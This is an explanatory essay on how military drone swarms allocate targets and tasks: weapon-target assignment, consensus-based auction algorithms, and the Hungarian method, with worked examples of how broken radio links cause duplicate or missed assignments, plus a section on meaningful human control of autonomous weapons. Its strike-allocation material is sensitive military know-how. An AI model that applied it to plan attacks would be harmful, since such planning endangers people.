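# How drone swarms divide targets among themselves when communications fail, and what human choice remains

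## The assignment problem and what broken links do to it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate to reach a common goal. Armed forces expect to use swarms to search an area, guard a perimeter or attack. Each use requires deciding which drone does which job, which engineers call task allocation. When the job is to attack a particular target, the problem is called target assignment, and operations researchers studied it for missiles well before anyone applied it to drones.

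There is no agreed definition of "swarm". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, count any group of robots that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. They report that some experts would accept two machines, while others want at least 40. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, are much stricter. They require the drones to keep a shared picture of the situation up to date, choose their next move jointly, and be able to continue after losing any one machine. This excludes a hundred drones under one operator, and drones that follow a leader. Bates runs a company that sells software for such swarms, and she and Quick urge the Pentagon to buy it. Their distinction is still useful, because the effect of a broken radio link depends on whether an operator or leader assigns the targets or the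 drones do so jointly.

### Who hands out the tasks

The simplest arrangement gives every drone its own operator. People divide the work by talking to each other, so the drones need no software for it. But this requires a lot of staff. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Each drone also depends on its own link to its operator.

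Under central planning, the drones send their observations to one computer, which decides who does what and sends back orders. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, says this reaches a good answer quickly if there is enough bandwidth. But Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, describe the central computer as a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure. Designers can reduce the risk of losing it by naming successors. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention schemes in which the drone with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over from a lost controller if it is capable of leading.

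In a swarm with a lead drone, a person gives the leader goals and targets, and the leader plans in the air and tells the followers what to do. The link to the ground can therefore carry much less traffic. Bigger swarms can have several leaders, each with its own squad. Instructions take longer to pass down as the group grows, so this arrangement seems to suit small groups best.

Under full decentralization, no single machine holds the plan. Each drone runs the same software on its own data and whatever messages reach it, and the drones arrive at an assignment by exchanging messages. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a method in which drones bid for tasks and pass the bids around until they agree on the winners. Drones can also coordinate without messages by watching their neighbours, as fish in a school do. This leaves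 no messages to jam, but *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) says it makes coordination less efficient. Scharre adds that the specific actions of a fully decentralized swarm are harder to predict, which matters to whoever has to answer for them.

Jamming, which means deliberately drowning radio signals in noise, explains much of the military interest. RBC-Ukraine's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ* describes software that NATO is testing from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The drone analyses its video on board, so it keeps working even when the enemy has completely suppressed the signal. Bates and Quick imagine a swarm whose drones stay coordinated over short-range links while the enemy jams the connection to headquarters.

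Communications can fail in two ways. If the drones lose contact with their operators but can still communicate with each other, a decentralized swarm can go on assigning tasks as before, but without supervision. The assignment itself starts to go wrong when the drones lose contact with each other.

### The problem in symbols

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard form of the weapon-target assignment problem. There are targets $i$, each with a value $a_i$, and weapon types $j$, with $D_j$ of each type available. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that one weapon of type $j$ succeeds against target $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the number of them sent there. The task is to choose whole numbers $x_{ij}$ that achieve

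$$\min \sum_i a_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le D_j .$$

A target's chance of surviving is the product of the chances that each weapon assigned to it fails. The goal is to find the assignment that minimizes the sum, over all targets, of each target's value times its chance of surviving. If each drone carries one weapon, or is the weapon, then $j$ runs over the drones and every $x_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. Multiplying the failure chances assumes that the weapons fail independently, which is optimistic if the same fog blinds all of them.

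The same arithmetic applies to harmless jobs. Suppose three drones have to photograph two sites, one worth 10 and the other worth 3, and each attempt yields a usable picture half the time. The first drone at the big site adds 5 in expected value, a second adds 2.5 and a third adds 1.25. The first drone at the small site adds 1.5. The best plan sends two drones to the big site and one to the small one, which leaves an expected value of 4 uncollected. With only two drones, both should go to the big site.

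Sending several drones to one task can be the right choice, and so can leaving a task undone. From outside, a planned pairing may look the same as a duplicate assignment, where two drones pursue a task the plan meant for one.

Mammadov and colleagues build their method on this extra gain from one more weapon, the marginal return. They object that ordinary auction methods typically treat a task's value to one drone as independent of which other drones take it, which is plainly untrue here. They also assume that each drone knows only its own weapons' data and the targets it can observe. It doesn't know how many other drones there are, and it learns about their choices only through messages.

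When a link breaks, a drone may not know that two others have already taken the big site. It will then estimate its own contribution there at 5, when the true figure is 1.25. If none of the three drones can hear each other, all of them go to the big site and leave 4.25 uncollected, only slightly more than the 4 left by the best plan. The loss is larger when the drones are more reliable. At a 90% success rate, the best plan leaves only 0.4, while sending all three to the big site leaves 3.01.

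The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to find the best assignment quickly in every large case. Exact solvers can handle small cases. For larger ones, a common shortcut assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it adds most, as in the photography example. Norkin points out that the problem is easier if every target gets exactly one shot, because the product disappears and the problem becomes linear. He also extends the basic form to include the cost of the weapons and to let a planner require near-certain success against a particular target. All these versions take the values $a_i$ and the probabilities $p_{ij}$ as inputs from outside the model.

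### Links that come and go

Communications are usually modelled as a graph, with a dot for each drone and a line between any two that can exchange messages. Lines appear and vanish as the drones move, so the graph is written $G(t) = (V, E(t))$, where $V$ is the set of drones and $E(t)$ is the set of links that exist at time $t$. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Reconnection for Multi-Robot Networks using Adaptive Prescribed-Time CBFs*, draw a line whenever two robots are within a fixed range of each other. The graph is connected if a message can get from any drone to any other, directly or by relay. Otherwise the swarm is partitioned, meaning it has split into groups that cannot reach one another by radio. Losing a single drone can cause this. If five drones are strung out in a line, each in range only of its neighbours, losing the middle one leaves two pairs that cannot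 reach each other.

Drones can still cooperate after their network splits into disconnected groups. A network that is never connected at any one instant can still connect over time, as *Temporal Cliques Admit Sparse Spanners* (2018) explains, because a drone can hold a message and pass it on later. Researchers commonly assume that the links appearing over some finite period together form a connected graph, and *On the Connectivity of Unions of Random Graphs* (2017) examines how long that takes when links are random. Liu and colleagues design their robots to meet this condition by having them scatter to work and come back into range by a deadline. Their paper states that if the combined links form a connected graph, information from every robot can reach all the others by the end of the period.

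That is not quite right, because a message gets through only if the links along its path come up in the right order. Suppose drone B is in touch with C for one minute and with A the next. Over the two minutes the links join all three, and news from C reaches A through B, but news from A reaches B only after B has lost C. The robots of Liu and colleagues repeat their meetings every window, so A's news would still reach C one window late, which may be too late to be of use to a drone about to commit to a task.

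A communication link can fail partially, losing some messages but delivering others. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests six allocation methods in simulation under three models of message loss that differ in important ways.

With independent loss, each copy of a message has the same probability of being dropped, whatever happens to the others. Repetition works well against this kind of loss. If the link loses 30% of messages, three copies are all lost only 2.7% of the time.

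The Gilbert–Elliott model describes bursty loss as a link that switches between a good state and a bad one and tends to stay in whichever state it is in. With the persistence Lott and Honary chose, a link that loses 30% of messages overall, once bad, stays bad for the next message 86% of the time. Three copies sent in a row are then all lost in about 22% of cases, roughly eight times as often as if each message had the same 30% chance of loss independently.

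The paper models signal loss with Rayleigh fading, in which the signal weakens as the drones move apart and also fluctuates randomly. A message arrives if the remaining signal exceeds the receiver's sensitivity. In the paper's settings, doubling the distance cuts the average received power to an eighth. Message losses therefore depend on the assignment itself, since sending a drone to a remote task makes that drone harder to reach afterwards.

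In all three cases, the simulation determines separately for each receiver whether a message arrives, so one drone may get a claim that its neighbour misses. Their records then differ. If the missing message reported a finished visit, a second drone may keep the task on its list and repeat the visit.

None of these models includes an opponent. A jammer can pick the worst moment to interfere, and a swarm may also go quiet on purpose because, as Mammadov and colleagues note, radio emissions can reveal the drones' positions. I expect a method to perform somewhat better under random loss than against someone trying to break it.

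### Which part of an attack decision the algorithm makes

An engagement decision, the decision to use a weapon against something, breaks down into steps. An allocation algorithm performs only some of them.

| Step | Where it sits in the formula | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of target are allowed | The list of targets $i$ | People, in advance or during the mission |
| What each target is worth | The values $a_i$ | People, directly or through a scoring rule |
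| Which drone takes which target | The choices $x_{ij}$ | The allocation algorithm |
| When | Absent from the basic form | Often the algorithm, where it also puts each drone's tasks in order |
| Release of the weapon | Absent | An operator, or the drone's own software |

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give an example in which human and machine decisions are clearly divided. A human operator decides which target to attack and authorizes the swarm as a whole, and the drones work out which of them should do it, based on factors like proximity and payload. The algorithm decides little there that would worry a commander. But if the swarm has a long list of approved targets and too few drones, the third step starts to settle questions that belong to the first two. The allocation then determines which approved targets the swarm attacks at all, just as it left the small site without a drone in the two-drone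 photography example. The values $a_i$ drive that choice.

The table also leaves out the judgement that the object in front of the camera is of an allowed kind, which the allocation algorithm takes as given. If recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the algorithm will assign a drone to the tractor. RBC-Ukraine reports that in a Swedish trial in January 2026, a single drone found and identified the possible threats, used preset priorities to pick the most valuable, an armoured engineering vehicle, and steered its explosive there without a direct command. People had drawn the map that the drone relied on, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

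The phrase "meaningful human control" raises the question of whether that is enough human involvement. It means that people, and not only machines, must in substance govern the use of force, but what this demands in practice is disputed. The difficulty, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also calls for binding law. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*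 (2026).

Swarms make the standard harder to apply because nobody can steer each of a hundred drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that control has to shift to the swarm as a whole, though they concede that no general method explains how rules for single robots produce the group's behaviour. People still exercise control before launch, they argue, by setting the objectives, developing the targets, choosing the weapons and deciding the conditions of use. But the limits people set can be coarse. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft, someone asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to give them a box of airspace instead.

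## How drones divide tasks by bidding

When a planner gives a swarm a box of airspace and a list of tasks, the drones still have to settle which of them does which task. One widely studied method is an auction. Each drone uses a formula called the score function to calculate how much it would contribute to the mission by doing a task, and announces the result as its bid. The highest bid wins the task. The drones don't need to know each other's position, fuel or equipment, because each bid combines these factors into one number.

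People still have to supply the formula. In *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Johnson (2012) expects this to remain so for the foreseeable future.

### Auctions with an auctioneer

The standard auction method for assignment problems dates from 1979, and its inventor explains it in a later article, Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms*. There are $n$ people and $n$ objects, and each person gets one object. Object $j$ is worth $a_{ij}$ to person $i$ and has a price $p_j$, so each person wants the object with the largest $a_{ij}-p_j$. A person who doesn't have it takes it from whoever does and raises its price by

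$$\gamma_i = v_i - w_i + \varepsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ is the net value of that person's best object, $w_i$ is the net value of the second best, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive amount. Without $\varepsilon$, a person who likes two objects equally would raise the price by nothing, and several people could go on taking the same objects from each other forever. With it, every bid makes the object dearer, and the losers eventually turn to something else.

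Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have to take one task each, with these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Drone B | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Drone C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and all prices start at zero. Task 1 is worth 2 points more to A than task 2, so A takes it and raises its price to 2.25. At that price, task 1 is still worth 6.75 to B, against 4 for task 2, so B takes it from A and raises the price by 3, to 5.25. Task 1 is now worth only 4.75 to A, so A moves to task 2 and raises its price to 3.5. C now gets more from task 3, at 5, than from either of the others. The auction ends with A on task 2, B on task 1 and C on task 3, for a total of 22, which is the best possible. B outbid A for task 1 because B's next-best task was worth 5 points less to it, while A's was worth only 2 points less.

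Bertsekas shows that the final total is always within $n\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If all the values are whole numbers and $\varepsilon$ is below $1/n$, as it is here, the total is exactly the best possible. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the bidding take longer, since for many problems the number of rounds grows in proportion to the largest value divided by $\varepsilon$. Bidders can even act on out-of-date prices, but something still has to keep track of each object's current price and holder.

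A ground computer could do that for a swarm. Johnson isn't very worried about losing it, because two or three backup sites can take over. But he notes that a drone that does its own planning can react faster to what it has just seen.

A simpler auction drops the prices and hands out tasks one at a time, like the shortcut in the photography example. The highest bid across all tasks wins its task, and bidding starts again for the rest. Researchers call this the sequential greedy algorithm. In the example, A wins task 1 at 10, C wins task 2 at 7, and B is left with task 3 at 2. The total of 19 is 3 points worse than in the auction with prices, because a plain score doesn't reflect how badly a drone will do if it loses. The method needs no auctioneer if every drone can hear every other. Johnson objects that the whole fleet has to synchronize for every task it hands out, which is very difficult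 or impossible on a poor network.

### One task per drone

In another MIT thesis, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, Brunet (2008) presented a family of auctions for search-and-track missions that need no auctioneer. Choi and colleagues published them the following year in the form that later work builds on. Every drone has its own copy of the record an auctioneer would keep, and neighbours compare copies until they match.

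In the simpler of the two methods, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), a drone holds at most one task. Drone $i$ keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of on each task $j$, written $y_{ij}$, with every entry starting at zero. The drones then repeat two steps.

In the selection step, a drone without a task looks for tasks where its own score $c_{ij}$ is higher than the recorded bid $y_{ij}$. It claims the one it scores highest on and writes that score into its list.

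In the consensus step, it swaps lists with its neighbours and keeps the largest entry for each task:

$$y_{ij} \leftarrow \max_{k} \, y_{kj} ,$$

where $k$ runs over the drone itself and every neighbour it can hear. If somebody else has made a higher bid on its task, it gives the task up and goes back to selecting. A fixed rule, such as preferring the lower identification number, settles ties.

The same three drones can still divide the tasks when A and C are out of each other's range and only B can reach both. In the first round, A claims task 1 with a bid of 10, B claims task 1 with 9, and C claims task 2 with 7. After the first swap, B has received A's and C's bids. It has lost task 1 and its bid of 4 for task 2 can't beat C's 7, so in the second round it claims task 3 with a bid of 2. In the next swap, B sends its new claim to both drones, along with A's bid to C and C's bid to A. All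 three drones now list 10, 7 and 2 as the highest bids for tasks 1, 2 and 3, and nothing changes after that. A has task 1, C has task 2 and B has task 3, for a total of 19, the same as in the greedy auction.

If the link between A and B fails before the bidding starts, A claims task 1, hears from no other drone and keeps it. B and C exchange lists, and B also keeps task 1 because its bid of 9 is the highest for that task on either list. C keeps task 2. The bidding then ends in both parts of the swarm, with two drones heading to task 1 and none to task 3. If the second visit to task 1 adds nothing, the total falls to 17.

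Every drone's list shows that task 3 has no bidder, but no drone can take it because each already has its one task. If each drone could take two tasks and the scores stayed fixed, A would claim tasks 1 and 2, B task 1, and C tasks 2 and 3. The swarm would then cover task 3, but it would visit tasks 1 and 2 twice each.

If the link comes back before B sets off, one swap repairs the assignment. B learns of A's 10, drops task 1 and claims task 3. If B has already flown most of the way to task 1, the algorithm makes the same correction, but B has wasted the trip.

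### Several tasks per drone

Drones that plan only one task ahead tend to waste effort. Johnson describes drones that travel for a long time towards a task, then lose it to a higher bid before they arrive. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), a more general method by Choi and colleagues, lets each drone claim up to $L_t$ tasks, which it keeps in an ordered list called its bundle.

Drones could bid on whole bundles, and this would account for the fact that two neighbouring tasks go well together. But 20 tasks yield 1,860,480 different ordered bundles of five, and any two bundles that share a single task conflict. In CBBA the drones therefore bid on tasks separately and build their bundles one task at a time. Each drone keeps:

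- its bundle, in the order in which it claimed the tasks;
- its path, which holds the same tasks in the order in which it will fly to them, with a planned time for each;
- a list $z_i$ of who is winning each task, as far as it knows;
- a list $y_i$ of the winning bids;
- a list $s_i$ of time stamps, showing when it last had news of each other drone, directly or through a neighbour.

The bid on a task is the amount by which it would raise the total score of the drone's path if the drone put it in the best available place. If $S_i(p)$ is the score of path $p$, and $p \oplus_n j$ is that path with task $j$ inserted at position $n$, the bid is

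$$c_{ij}(p_i) = \max_n \left[ S_i(p_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(p_i) \right].$$

Suppose a drone is on a straight road, with site P 2 km ahead and site Q 3 km behind, and flies 1 km a minute. Each site starts with a value of 100 and loses 10% of its remaining value every minute until the drone arrives. Flying straight to P would earn 81 and flying straight to Q would earn 72.9, so the drone claims P first and bids 81. If it then goes on to Q, it arrives after seven minutes and gains 47.8. If it visits Q first, it gains 72.9 there but reaches P after eight minutes, when P is worth 43.0, so the total rises by only 34.9. The drone therefore plans to visit Q after P and bids 47.8 for it.

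A drone adds a task only if its bid beats the one on record, and it continues until its bundle is full or it can't outbid any other drone. Johnson's version adds a rule that a new task cannot shift the planned times of tasks already in the path. This sometimes lowers the score, but other drones may be relying on those times.

Suppose another drone outbids this one for P. The bid of 47.8 for Q was based on going to P first. Without that trip, Q is worth 72.9 to this drone, but if the old bid stood, a drone that could get only 60 from Q would win it. So a drone that loses a task has to release that task and every task it added afterwards, then bid again. It keeps the tasks it claimed earlier, because those bids didn't depend on the lost task.

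This creates a difficulty that CBAA doesn't have. In CBAA, a drone gives up a task only when it is outbid, so the highest recorded bid is always still valid. In CBBA, a drone may withdraw the highest bid on Q because it lost P. Other drones may still have the withdrawn bid on their lists, and if they always kept the largest bid, this one would block lower bids forever. The time stamps prevent this by showing which of two drones has more recent information about the bidder.

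When a message arrives, the receiver goes through the tasks one by one. It can update its entry by copying the sender's, reset the entry to "no winner", or leave it alone. Johnson's thesis sets out which to do for every combination of winners that the two drones may have on record. These are some of the cases:

| Winner on the sender's list | Winner on the receiver's list | What the receiver does |
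|---|---|---|
| The sender | The receiver | Updates if the sender's bid is higher |
| A third drone | The same third drone | Updates if the sender has later news of that drone |
| A third drone | The receiver | Updates if the sender has later news of that drone and the bid is higher |
| Nobody | The sender | Updates, so that it also lists nobody |
| The receiver | The sender | Resets |

The last row covers the case in which each drone lists the other as the winner, so neither would do the task. Clearing the entry reopens the bidding.

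### What the proofs guarantee

The bidding ends because the winning bids become final in turn, starting with the highest. In the example, the highest score anywhere in the swarm is A's 10 on task 1. No other drone can beat it, and A will never withdraw it, because task 1 is the first in A's bundle and its score depends on no other task. Each exchange carries the bid at least one link further, so after $D$ exchanges every drone has it on record, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two drones that are furthest apart. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest bid, given the first, and so on down the list.

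The number of rounds is therefore at most $N_{\min} D$, where $N_{\min}$ is the number of assignments the swarm can make. This is the smaller of the number of tasks and the number of drones times $L_t$. For the three drones in a line, the bound is three assignments times a diameter of two, or six rounds, though they needed two.

The argument works only if a bid can't go up because the drone has added other tasks first. Otherwise a late bid could overturn one that everybody had already accepted. Choi and colleagues call this condition diminishing marginal gain:

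$$c_{ij}(p_i) \ge c_{ij}(p_i \oplus_n m) \quad \text{for every other task } m \text{ and position } n .$$

The condition is that a task must not become more valuable to a drone because the drone has taken on other tasks. Rewards that fade with time meet this condition, because adding a stop to a journey never gets a drone to its next stop sooner. Tasks that make each other more valuable violate it.

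CBBA reaches the same assignment as the sequential greedy auction, so it has the same guarantee of quality. If returns diminish and the drones have accurate situational awareness, the total score is at least half of the best possible. The argument is simplest when each drone takes one task. When the greedy auction gives a task to a drone at score $v$, it rules out at most two pairings in the best assignment, one that gave this drone a different task and one that gave this task to a different drone. Both were still available at that moment, so neither can be worth more than $v$. The best total therefore can't be more than twice the greedy one.

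The result can come close to that limit. If drone A scores 10 on the first task and 9 on the second, and drone B scores 9 and 0, the greedy auction gives A the first task and B the second, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would bring the total to 18.

CBBA typically achieves more than half of the best possible score. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier simulations, partly by the same group, in which it reached 93%. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 81–84% on 4,000 random maps with 5 to 20 robots, and in several settings some runs fell below 65%. That study measured the total distance the robots travelled, which CBBA's usual scores aren't designed to minimise, and compared CBBA with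 the researchers' own method, which bids on groups of nearby tasks and reached about 97%. Every robot could communicate with every other in those tests, so the shortfall comes from bidding on tasks one at a time, not from communication failures.

Another limit is that CBBA gives each task to at most one drone. To send two drones to the big site in the earlier photography example, a designer would have to list it as two tasks, one worth 5 and the other 2.5.

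When the network's links keep changing, the bidding still ends if the links that appear in each time window of some fixed length together connect the whole swarm. As long as the drones keep repeating their lists, at least one more drone learns of a bid in each window until all of them know it, because some link joins a drone that knows the bid to one that doesn't. In a swarm of three, a bid reaches every drone within two windows. If the swarm stays split, there is no limit on how long a bid can take to reach every drone, and each part settles on its own assignment.

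### Agreeing on a poor assignment

Choi and colleagues also show that the drones reach a conflict-free assignment even when their situational awareness differs. The drones compare bids and time stamps, which mean the same to all of them, so none has to check another's reasons. The alternative is to make the drones' pictures of the situation agree before planning, which, as Johnson and colleagues note, may take a long time and a lot of data.

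But errors in the bids go straight into the assignment. Suppose C misjudges its position and scores task 1 at 11 when the true score is 6. C wins task 1, A moves to task 2 and B gets task 3. All three lists match, and the true total is 16. Suppose instead that B overrates task 1 at 12. The drones then reach the best assignment by accident, with A on task 2, B on task 1 and C on task 3. Nothing in their records distinguishes the two cases, and a deliberately false bid would be just as hard to detect.

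This is why the drones need accurate awareness for the guarantee of half the best score, but not for the guarantee of agreement. Even drones with accurate awareness only maximize the score function, which Johnson points out is usually an approximation itself.

### Saving time and messages

CBBA as first published assumes that all the drones exchange lists in step, which the MIT group found hard to arrange outside a simulation. They tried timing the exchanges with a common heartbeat, but a slow beat left drones that had finished early idle, and a fast one made some drones miss the exchange, as if their links had failed. They also tried making every drone wait until it had heard from all the others, but then a single drone out of range could hold up the whole fleet. Johnson writes that these effects were "crippling the convergence of the algorithm" whenever communication was less than perfect.

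The asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each drone build its bundle and process messages on its own schedule. Each winning bid includes the time it was made, so a drone can sort out messages that arrive late or in the wrong order. Drones also follow rules for when to pass information on and when to withhold it because it is old. Johnson and colleagues tested this with software agents exchanging messages over a computer network. Eight agents dividing 35 tasks, with up to five tasks in a bundle, sent 956 messages, most of them in the first tenth of a second. When a new task then appeared every 0.2 seconds, the agents dealt with each one in less than a tenth of a second, using about 50 messages.

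When new tasks appeared every 0.05 seconds, the message traffic almost never stopped. There was no longer a moment when the whole swarm had agreed, so each agent had to judge for itself whether its bundle was settled. Under ACBBA, an agent that hears nothing affecting its bundle for longer than a set time limit assumes that it can start work. In the tests, the right limit hardly depended on the number of tasks or agents, so it is practical to set in advance. The tests varied the workload, though, and a broken link also produces silence. Drone A in the example, cut off from B, would wait out the limit, assume its bundle was settled and fly to task 1.

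ACBBA also lets one drone drop its whole bundle and rebuild it when something changes nearby, such as a new task appearing. Under the older scheme, the entire fleet had to plan again.

In *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, Buckman, How and Choi propose that when a new task appears, the drones release some of their existing tasks and bid on those together with the new one. Running CBBA again for one new task can take as many rounds as the original plan. Inserting the task into the existing bundles takes about as many rounds as the network's diameter, but drones with full bundles can't bid on it, even if they are the only ones able to do it. The number of tasks to release can be chosen, but they must be the ones with the lowest bids, which the drones added last, because releasing others could stop the bidding from settling.

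A simulation started with eight drones and 80 tasks, then added eight new tasks one after another. Releasing the 24 tasks with the lowest bids across the whole team took fewer rounds than a full replan but more than no replan, and the scores were generally close to those of the full replan. Having each drone release its own lowest bids was less reliable, and in some runs it took as long as a full replan. The team-wide method has a weakness on a broken network because each drone uses its own list to work out which 24 tasks to release, so the lists have to match before replanning begins.

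*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of CBBA that needs fewer messages. In ordinary CBBA, every drone broadcasts in every round. In this version, a drone broadcasts only if its record of the winning bids or winners has changed since the last round. In simulations with 5 to 50 drones, this cut the number of broadcasts by up to 52% when drones had one task each, and by up to 40% when they had four to eight tasks each. The drones travelled the same average distance and needed the same number of rounds as under ordinary CBBA. Computing the largest plans took almost 99 seconds on a powerful desktop machine. Sao and colleagues consider that feasible for real-time use, which seems optimistic for the smaller computers that drones carry.

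Their proof assumes a connected network that doesn't change and drones that exchange messages in step, and they leave lost messages to future work. On a network with broken links, their rule for staying quiet can leave two drones on the same task. Suppose the link between A and B fails before the bidding and later returns. A announced its bid of 10 while B couldn't receive it, and neither drone's list has changed since, so neither sends anything. Both go on to task 1, even though the link works again and a single message would have sent B to task 3. Ordinary CBBA avoids this because its drones keep resending their lists. An event-driven swarm could do the same by treating every new neighbour as an event, or by repeating its lists from time to time, though it would then save fewer messages.

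## Dividing tasks without an auction: shared calculation and learned policies

In an auction, a drone doesn't have to know what a task is worth to its teammates, as Braquet and Bakolas (2021) note in *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems*. An alternative, which engineers call implicit coordination, is to give every drone the same planning software and the same information about the whole team. The drones should then all reach the same plan without announcing claims.

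### Every drone solves the whole problem

Robohub describes the typical arrangement, in which each robot broadcasts what it observes and all of them run the same planning algorithm, presumably on the same information. Each drone also sends its position and fuel level. It ends up with a plan for the entire team and carries out only its own part. Whitten, Johnson and colleagues contrast this with the bundle algorithm, which makes drones agree on the solution rather than on the information behind it.

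Johnson, Choi and colleagues note in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* that shared information lets a team cooperate on tasks that depend on each other. If locating a distress beacon takes bearings from two drones, one drone alone contributes nothing, so in an auction both would bid zero and neither would claim the job. A program that plans for both drones at once can count the value of sending the pair.

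Shared calculation can fail when two drones have different information, because they can both calculate correctly and still disagree. Suppose two sites on a straight road need photographing, P at km 0 and Q at km 10. Drone A is at km 4, drone B is at km 6, and both run a program that minimizes the total distance flown. B's record still places A at km 7, where it was when their link last worked.

| Plan | Total distance on A's record (A at km 4) | Total distance on B's record (A at km 7) |
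|---|---|---|
| A to P, B to Q | 8 km | 11 km |
| A to Q, B to P | 12 km | 9 km |

A picks the first plan and flies to P. B picks the second and also flies to P, so no drone goes to Q. B is at km 6 and picks the second plan whenever its record places A beyond that point, so an error of just over 2 km in A's recorded position is enough. If the drones were 100 m apart, an error of just over 100 m would be enough.

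If A's own navigation were wrong and both drones had A at km 7, the result would be better. Both would choose the second plan and fly 12 km instead of 8, but they would photograph both sites. This method depends more on the drones having the same information than on that information being correct. In an auction, each drone would score the sites from its own position. A would claim P, B would claim Q, and B's old record of A would not affect the result.

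Drones with identical information can still choose different plans if two plans are equally good. If the drones were at km 2 and km 4 and the sites at km 8 and km 10, they would fly a total of 12 km under either pairing. All the drones need the same rule for choosing between such plans.

On a poor network, the drones may not be able to match their records before they plan. A drone also can't tell from its own view how much its record differs from the others'. *Toward multi-target self-organizing pursuit in a partially observable Markov game* (2022) makes this point about pursuers that each sort targets into groups from a partial view. It lets a target belong partly to several groups. This reduces the effect of the uncertainty, particularly when the pursuers can't communicate, but it doesn't make their views of the targets agree.

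### Finding the best match exactly

When each drone takes one task, the planning program can use the Hungarian method, which always finds the best total. It works with costs, so the scores of the three drones in the auction example have to become shortfalls from 10:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Drone B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Drone C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Each drone starts with its lowest-cost task. A and B both prefer task 1, C prefers task 2, and no drone prefers task 3. The method then lowers the costs of the neglected tasks by just enough to match another drone's current lowest. Lowering task 3 by 2 makes it equal to task 2 for C. Lowering task 3 by another 2, and task 2 by 2, makes task 2 equal to task 1 for A. B can now take task 1, A task 2 and C task 3, each at the lowest reduced cost available to that drone. The total cost before these reductions is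 8, or 22 points in the original scores.

No other assignment has a lower total cost. Each drone already has the task with its lowest subsidized cost, so the subsidized total can't be lower. The real total can't be lower either, because the subsidies add up to 6 whichever drone takes which task.

If every drone has the full table, each can run this alone. *A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (Chopra, Notarstefano and colleagues, 2018) removes the need for the full table. Each robot starts with its own row of costs and a list of the robots and tasks. The robots pass around a partial solution, which holds the current subsidies, a count of completed steps and a short list of robot–task pairs. With $r$ robots the list never exceeds $2r-1$ pairs, so ten robots exchange at most 19 pairs instead of 100 costs. Each robot that the next step depends on adds its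 best candidate. A robot that has all the candidates carries out the step and raises the count, and the others copy whichever solution has the highest count.

Chopra and colleagues prove that all the robots reach the same best assignment, in a number of rounds that grows at most with the cube of the team's size. Their simulations took far fewer rounds. They also tested the method on real robots that played music by driving to the right spot on a floor at the right moment. A person could change the piece from a tablet. These robots solved one matching after another, which gives workable routes but not the best ones.

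The proof assumes that the network is connected at all times, though Chopra and colleagues say it is enough for the links to connect the team over repeated time windows. The first step can't begin until some robot has heard every other robot's first choice, directly or through others. If A drops out before that and stays out of contact, B and C get no assignment, whereas in the auction the same break sent two drones to task 1 and left task 3 undone. A designer would probably want a time limit after which the drones fall back on a simpler method.

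Another version handles several tasks per drone by counting each drone more than once. For four drones and ten tasks, three copies of each drone and two dummy tasks give a 12-by-12 table, which the Hungarian method can solve in a single run. Each drone then puts the tasks assigned to its copies in order. Lott and Honary include this method in their simulations, and the drones send no allocation messages. Each drone works out the assignment from what it knows of the others' positions and finished tasks, which can lead to the error that sent A and B to the same site. The single table also doesn't account for a task becoming easier to reach once a drone is near it.

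### Mixing prediction with negotiation

*The hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm with imperfect situational awareness* (Johnson, Choi and How, 2014) describes HIPC, an algorithm designed to keep the speed of implicit coordination while catching its mistakes. Each drone plans for itself and part of the team, then the drones exchange plans to settle conflicts. Because they often predict each other correctly, they have fewer conflicts to settle, and in tests they agreed sooner.

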